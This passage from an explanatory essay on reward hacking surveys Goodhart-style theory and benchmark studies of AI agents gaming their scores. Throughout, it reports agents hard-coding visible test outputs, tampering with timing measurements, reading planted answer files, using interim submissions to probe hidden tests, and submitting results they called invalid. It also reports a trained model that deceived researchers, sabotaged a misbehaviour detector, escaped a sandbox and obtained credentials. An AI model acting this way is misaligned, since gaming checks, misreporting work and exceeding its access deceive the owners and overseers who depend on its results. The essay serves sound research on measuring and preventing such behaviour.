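The same act can belong to different categories depending on who does it. If the wholesaler resets her own timer, the effect is causal, but if an agent does it to earn a reward, the effect is adversarial. Regressional and extremal effects can arise without any tampering, when an honest person picks the attempt with the best score.

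### The best of 1,000 attempts

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a program. Each version's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an independent error $E$, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$.

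To find out how much of that is value, we can use a formula that Gao and colleagues prove. With both means at 0, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

Because the two variances are equal, the winning score is on average half value and half error, so the winning version is worth about 2.3. Choosing by true value would have picked a version worth about 3.2.

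The winner is still much better than a typical version, which is worth 0. More attempts widen the gap between score and value, but they also raise the value. With a million attempts, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. An owner who relies on the score will be disappointed, but she isn't worse off for having searched. Noisier scores make the disappointment bigger. If the error has nine times the variance of the value, the winner among 1,000 versions scores about 10.2 and is worth about 1.0.

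If the error is only timer noise, the wholesaler can time the winning program again. The new measurement will have a new error that averages 0, so the result will be about 2.3, close to the program's true score. But a program may also score well because it suits the test data, and that error will recur every time she runs it on the same data. She then needs new data, which is one reason to hold out some tests.

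### When errors can be enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial market returns are a standard example. A bug that occasionally makes a scoring program award an absurdly high score could produce similarly extreme errors.

Suppose the values are still normally distributed, as in the example, but the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. The highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts then typically scores about 38, but its value is only about 0.08. The highest-scoring of a million typically scores about 1,200, with a value of about 0.003. A single attempt is worth 0 on average, so searching helps a little at first, but the benefit then disappears because the attempt with the largest error scores highest almost regardless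 of its value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a score can rise while the real goal is missed, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors in the score. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of attempts scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all attempts as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normally distributed errors weaken the link between score and goal only slightly, but that with a thick enough tail, a higher score among the top-scoring attempts is associated with lower value.

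Developers who train a model on a reward often penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the KL divergence, which is zero if the new model gives every output the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities become more different. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model can behave exactly as before almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an extremely high reward. In the example above, scores over 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds about 20 to the average score but gives a KL divergence of only about 0.01, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers.

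Two real reward models looked much safer in tests. Their rewards for thousands of sampled texts were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for texts with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it can't rule out more exploitable ones.

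Selecting for high scores can fail even when the score's errors have light tails, if the error depends on the answer's true value. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for middling answers, those worth between −1 and 1. The score is then right on average at every level of quality. But if selection is strict enough, almost all the selected answers will be middling, because a middling answer with a lucky error can outscore an excellent one. Those answers are worth at most 1, however many attempts the agent makes.

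Capping the score limits how much an error can inflate it. The reward in *Accelerate Bench*, for example, can't exceed 1, so no loophole can score higher than a program that takes no time to run. But a cap can also erase differences that people care about. If the penalty for losses is capped too, an agent that trades shares has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Which proxies can nobody hack?

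Instead of asking how large the errors are, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies could never backfire. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may include random choices. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected score of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

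Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the score and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves fewer rooms clean. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot can't partly clean a room. Although this score leaves out the kitchen, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

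That changes if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy has a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and has a 50% chance of also cleaning the attic. The first policy has the higher expected score, 0.6 against 0.5, but it cleans 0.6 rooms on average, while the second cleans 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this nearly always happens. If the robot can vary its probabilities freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates all policies the same. The proof can be pictured as a map on which every point is a policy. Expected rewards are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so policies with the same score lie on straight lines, and so do policies with the same true reward.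 Unless the two sets of lines are parallel, moving in some direction on the map raises the score and lowers the true reward.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same score nor copies the true ranking. The wholesaler can't use this result directly, since she wants the agent to write programs she hasn't thought of. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because they still leave room for small variations.

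A hackable proxy may still work well, because the definition counts every disagreement between score and goal, including ones that no agent would ever come across. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. They note that a dishwashing score would give an agent no credit for solving climate change, but an agent is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

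*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, such as typical human driving, and optimising the proxy must make the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, picking the best of 1,000 attempts with normally distributed errors is not reward hacking, because the winner is worth 2.3, compared with 0 for a typical attempt.

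### What the objective leaves out

Most objectives include only some of the things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and the agent's objective includes some but not all of them.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising income ($A$), good engagement ($B$), variety ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$), and they value the outcome at $A + B + C + D$. Because attention and screen space are limited, $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2$ can't exceed 100. Variety and well-being are hard to measure, so the system is given only $A + B$ to maximize.

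Suppose income and engagement ($A$ and $B$) start at 1, variety and well-being ($C$ and $D$) start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The score is 2 and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources to income and engagement, the score and the total value both rise until all four attributes are at 5, where the score is 10 and the total value is 20. That is the highest possible total value, but the score keeps rising to its maximum of about 14.1, when variety and well-being are both at 0. The total value is then also about 14.1, which is less than at the start. An early check would have found that the proxy worked well.

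The damage can be worse under the general theorem than in the example, where the floor at 0 limits it. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the total value below any level you name if two conditions hold: moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one reason the first condition can hold, because a little more income is worth a lot at first but eventually very little.

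Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. If the agent has to leave every attribute the objective omits as it was, and the objective rates the others correctly, every gain in score is a real gain. But this requires the owner to protect things she may not have thought of. Alternatively, people can revise the objective as the work goes on, so that it always contains what matters most at that point. This works in their model if the agent changes the world slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources.

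Economists have studied much the same problem with people. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays someone to do several tasks. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) sets out a simple version in which pay depends on the measured result of each task, and the employee maximises expected pay minus the personal cost of the effort.

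Suppose the wholesaler's part-time programmer divides his hours between making the program fast and keeping it readable, and finds both equally tiring. If he earns a bonus only for speed, each hour on readability costs him money, so he spends no time on it, even if the bonus is small. A larger bonus only makes him work harder on speed. With a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer either task, so he may as well divide his time as the wholesaler asks. An employer who cares enough about the unmeasured task may therefore do best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom could thus explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who respond strongly to bonuses.

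*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this model to AI. Its main result, as summarised in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), is that an agent optimising a limited set of measures inevitably puts too little effort into qualities those measures omit. A fixed wage has no obvious counterpart for a system that learns from its score, though the closest is probably to optimise the score less.

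### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure this carefully for language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then use its predictions as the score. Finding out when that score stops tracking people's preferences would take an enormous number of human judgments, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its ratings, the "gold" scores, represented the real goal. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers and used them as proxies.

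They optimised against each proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score, which is 0 at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

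The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance.

In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers, since the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing from 1,000 answers lowers the score to about 0.95, and choosing from 60,000 lowers it to about 0.66, even though generating the extra answers costs more money.

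Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Gold scores could reach higher levels when the proxy was larger or had more training data. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal mechanism, because independent, normally distributed errors alone would never make the gold score fall.

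These experiments are four years old and used models that are small by today's standards, but later work has confirmed the overall pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 review, finds it across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and added a rule for the amount of data. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the greatest possible gain in the gold score grows roughly as

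$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The logic resembles that of the best of 1,000. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. It also suggests that once $K$ is about as large as $\log M$, further optimisation would bring little gain and may do harm. The predicted dependence on data fitted the measured peaks well, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The experiment also used simulated preferences and chose among ready-made answers instead of training a model on the score.

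It is less clear whether more capable AI systems over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence in both directions. In one study, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion, but in others, more capable agents often earned higher scores and lower true rewards than weaker ones. Both findings could be right, because a larger language model may understand better what people want, while a more capable agent may be better at finding loopholes.

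In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe in their model because doing that much damage takes skill. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and gives valuable results. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, so it has little bearing on an agent that has eight hours to speed up one program.

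Restricting an agent can also keep it from finding better solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised researchers, and argues that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a game with a move so unconventional that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. A limit that kept the program close to human play might have ruled out that move.

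### How far the theory reaches

None of these results predicts how large the gap will be for a particular task. The best of 1,000 attempts was worth 2.3 with one kind of error and 0.08 with another, and the wholesaler can't know in advance which kind her tests have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the four mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce what people get. How often agents game their scores has to be measured.

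The theorems also apply only when the metric differs from the goal. If someone wants the prime factors of a number, no wrong answer can pass the check, so there is nothing to exploit. In the formula for the best of 1,000, the error then has a variance of 0, and the score equals the value.

Whether correct factors are enough depends on what the person wanted them for. Suppose a security team asks an agent to factor a key because the team wants to know whether an attacker could compute the factors. If the agent finds them in a file that somebody forgot to delete, they are correct, but the team still doesn't know whether an attacker could compute them.

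## How often do AI agents game the score?

To measure gaming, researchers need tasks on which they can tell a real success from a fake one. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks, each with a known shortcut. In each task, an agent gets a table of data and writes a program that predicts one column from the others. It can score the program on a public test set any number of times, and its goal is the best public score. The researchers then score the final program on a hidden set that doesn't contain the shortcut.

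In one task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict depends partly on a pattern shared by all entities and partly on a fixed amount specific to each one. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can score very well on that test by looking up each entity's average. The hidden set has new entities, which have no average to look up. In another task, the public test rows are near-copies of training rows. In the last one, the values are coin flips, so the honest answer is that nobody can predict them.

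Seven agents produced 1,258 runs, and two AI judges classed an average of 57.1% of them as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest (20.8%), but Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Agents took the shortcut far more often with the repeated entities (82.5%) and the near-copies (72.5%) than with the coin flips (16.3%).

In half of the runs, the instructions included a rule that an improvement didn't count if it relied on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities. The rate was 60.2% without this rule and 54.0% with it, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference.

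### Did the agents just do as they were told?

Without the rule, there is a good defence of what the agents did. Their instructions described the goal as "simple": get the lowest error. The agents could not alter the evaluator or use the test answers, but nothing stopped them from averaging by entity. The instructions even included a sample log in which someone had tried averaging by group and dropped the idea after a poor score.

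A company that wants to predict how much its existing customers will spend next month should probably use each customer's average. This method fails only if the program must make predictions for new customers, and nobody had told the agents that it would. The judges' definition also covered ordinary optimisation that did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one, whatever the agent intended. The 60.2% is therefore better evidence that the public score was a poor proxy than that agents used illegitimate means.

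The defence is much weaker for the runs with the rule, because the rule named the shortcuts. An agent could still break it by accident, since predicting from the most similar rows is a standard method and picks up near-copies automatically. The agents' notes are better evidence. Prasad and colleagues had another AI judge read the notes from the 681 runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. This judge found some awareness of a problem in 92.4% of the runs, but that figure includes general worries about overfitting. The agent named the shortcut or questioned the method in 59.3% of the runs, and described the method as invalid or doubtful in only 16.6%.

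Some agents took the shortcut on the same data both with and without the rule. With the rule, 26.5% of them called the method invalid or doubtful but submitted the result anyway, up from 9.7% without it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. MIRI, an AI safety institute, reports in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that the models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the gamed runs. They often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so an owner who reads an agent's notes may find a confident account of a worthless result.

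### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents got a full description of each task and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined those features, as real users would, without requiring anything that the description left out. *SpecBench* measured gaming as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

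All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between their pass rates on the visible and hidden tests was at most about 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution of less than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks with one of more than 25,000 lines. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, but instead wrote a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent kept the fake because it had the higher visible score.

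Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database program that handled each feature correctly on its own and passed all the visible tests, but failed 65% of the hidden ones because its features didn't work together. The program was unfinished, and the visible tests couldn't detect that. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill.

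Asking agents to reflect on their work doesn't reliably reduce gaming. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their progress for signs of gaming after every improvement in the score. With these reviews, the share of optimisations that improved the test score but not real performance fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on code for graphics processors, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. When the researchers triggered reviews at random on the graphics code, a 15% chance of a review after each step helped, but chances of 10% and 20% did not, so the benefit at 15% looks more like noise than a real effect.

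Prasad and colleagues also found that making agents label each experiment as valid or invalid did not reduce reward hacking. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them.

### An impossible speed

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) tests a task closer to the wholesaler's job of making a program faster. Fifteen combinations of model and agent software each had two hours and one graphics processor to make a language model answer as fast as possible. They could use almost any method, but the instructions prohibited tampering with the measurement or swapping in another model. A result counted only if the model kept at least 95% of its original accuracy and an AI judge found no cheating.

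The judge flagged 11 of the 180 runs, or 6.1%. The researchers checked 50 runs by hand and found one violation the judge had missed and no false positives. Another 52 runs, nearly five times as many as were flagged, failed for less suspicious reasons, such as a server that didn't work or a model that had become too inaccurate.

In one flagged run, the agent's server reported an absurd speed of 118 million tokens per second after the agent interfered with the measurement. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 when the minimum was 121.6. A speed this absurd is easy to catch, but a dishonest gain of 20% would be much more dangerous because the task's owner would have no reason to doubt it.

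Three of the models also had runs of up to eight hours. The longer runs brought more failures and more flags for cheating, which partly explains why two of the models did slightly worse with eight hours than with two. An ordinary search over the software's settings made the model 11.5 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 8.1 times for the best agent in two hours. Such a search can't tamper with the clock, because it can change only the settings people give it.

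### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In some runs, for example, the model used interim submissions to learn about hidden tests.

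METR's standard method counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. This figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the same runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a time horizon of more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

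Excluding the runs with detected cheating gives an estimate of about 71 hours, but the confidence interval extends from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative if the model cheats more on tasks it finds hard. Undetected cheating would inflate all three estimates.

METR considers none of these time-horizon estimates a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that represents more than a year of progress even if horizons double every 89 days. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

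### Are newer models more honest?

Gaming was already common in 2025. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that METR found older models such as o3 gaming some tasks in up to 100% of runs when they could see how the scoring worked.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models. It gives agents tasks that call for independent work and plants a clue to a ready-made answer. In one task, the agent competes to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata mentions a file with the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. Across ten kinds of task, overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then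 opened them in the next step.

Some of the newest models seem better. On the nine categories that measure actions rather than flattery, Opus 5 averaged 48.8%, while its successor Opus 5.5 averaged about 11%. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in that test. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok and Gemini also had very high rates in CheatBench, so the worst models were broadly the same in both tests, though the measured rates differed.

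In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what such results can show.

But the improvement isn't uniform. Opus 5.5 tried to cheat in 62% of CheatBench's mathematics runs. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, cheated less than three newer models on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the clues and acted on fewer of those they found. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 0.8% rate, is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wants something else. A test built around forbidden shortcuts could easily miss this behavior.

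Cheating rates depend on the agent software and the instructions as well as the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its maker's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told this.

Falling rates could be a bad sign. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty didn't cheat any less, which is slightly reassuring.

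Even a very low rate of cheating may be too high for reliable delegation. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

### What a model learns by cheating

Training on a verifier rewards whatever raises the score, including exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's finding that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Rewarding honesty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

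A model that learns to cheat at programming may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In an Anthropic study from November 2025, researchers gave a model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to deceive people about its goals and cooperate with imagined criminals, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Standard corrective training made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

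Giving the model permission to cheat during training greatly reduced these side effects, while strict warnings made them worse. This is probably because rewarding a model for a forbidden exploit also teaches it to disobey, which doesn't happen if the instructions allow the exploit. The wholesaler isn't training her agent, so this result doesn't give her a reason to let it cheat.

Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which researchers trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model then escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Because the researchers designed the study to investigate such behaviour, it shows that training on loopholes can lead to it, but not how often it does.

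At least one serious case happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents with reduced safeguards that OpenAI was evaluating compromised research infrastructure and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues report that reward gaming contributed to the incident.

### Do tests built to tempt agents tell us about ordinary work?

BAITBENCH and CheatBench give agents an opportunity to cheat, much like leaving the answer in a file next to the task. Most offices don't do that, so the benchmarks' rates show how often agents take such an opportunity but are little guide to how often they encounter one.

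Agents cheat much less in tests that weren't designed to tempt them. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, relied on published solutions or overwritten tests. In another study it cites, agents with web search found the answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. Prasad and colleagues first tried to provoke cheating in Karpathy's autoresearch loop, in which an agent repeatedly tries to improve a small language model. They put the agents under pressure and set unreachable targets, but saw no clear cheating.

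Agents also look for shortcuts when nobody has planted any. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult problems from large open-source projects, after removing every later version of the code and blocking internet access. Nearly all of the eight models with downloadable weights still searched for the finished solution, mostly on the harder problems. One reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose makers might have left the fix behind, and searched several places for it before working on the problem itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search for the finished solution. Gui may be counting some innocent acts, since an engineer could have good reasons to look through the installed libraries, but that doesn't explain searching for the answer itself.

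Researchers have also seen agents game the score outside such tests. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's makers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that his team first noticed shortcuts when agents were doing ordinary freelance jobs. An agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, for example. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, mostly leaving out staged tests, with 16 of them new and from the scientists involved. In one, an AI system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success. The researchers chose these cases because they were surprising, so the cases show that agents can game the score without being baited, but not how often they do so.

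Both sets of figures can be right. The share of jobs that an agent games is the chance that it finds an opportunity multiplied by the chance that it then takes it. If it finds one in 5% of ordinary jobs and takes it 60% of the time, it games 3% of them. A baited test with a rate of 60% would then greatly overstate gaming in ordinary work, though it would still indicate the risk when a verifier is badly protected. Agents may also find more opportunities as they get better at exploring their surroundings.

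Even if the average rate of gaming is 3%, the rate can be much higher on hard jobs, where agents have more reason to game the score. Agents also succeed honestly less often on hard jobs, so a passing result there deserves more suspicion for both reasons.

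## Does work that passes automatic tests satisfy the people who need it?

An agent that never games its score can still deliver work that its owner can't use. Measuring how often this happens requires showing work that passed its tests to the people who would use it. In March 2026, METR published a study that did this with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which agents fix problems in real open-source software. OpenAI had already audited whether the benchmark's tests were fair, and METR studied whether the people who run these projects would want the fixes that pass.

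### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project's official code. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes to the code, that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that this happened on only one of the 27 tasks involved.

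The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. It made allowances for the AI models by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

Reviewers sometimes turn down good work, so METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though they considered about 85% of them at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore treats 68% as the most that any author could expect and adjusts the models' results accordingly:

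$$\text{adjusted acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{0.68}.$$

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By the adjusted rate, a little over 40% of the passing patches were not good enough, which METR describes as roughly half.

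The adjustment is rough. Dividing by 0.68 is right only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad ones, a raw rate of 34% means 41% of the patches are good, not 50%. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 55% would leave an average gap of about 16 points. The gap also appears in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

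### Why they said no

Many rejections were for poor code quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected patches solved the problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests without solving the problem at all.

Successive Claude models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed the tests but didn't work. Claude Opus 4 got few more patches accepted than its predecessor, but on many tasks where that model had failed the tests, Opus 4's only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

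GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models, but this was not apparent from its test results. It passed the tests on 61 tasks, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes when judged by the tests and 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimates were 50 minutes and 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizons.

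It is much less clear whether the gap is growing, and five models are too few to settle the question. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

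METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. All the models ran in the same agent software, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to agents from late 2026. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have inflated the baseline and made the models look worse.

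A smaller METR study from August 2025 had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed, and considered none of them ready to use. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The maintainers in the later study were told to ignore missing tests, so their decisions may understate how much work remained.

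METR thinks it fairly unlikely that AI systems will maintain software in their own way, with less need for the documentation and style that help people read code, because such standards help any large project as it grows. AI agents may already satisfy more owners of smaller projects, which often have looser standards.

### Freelance jobs

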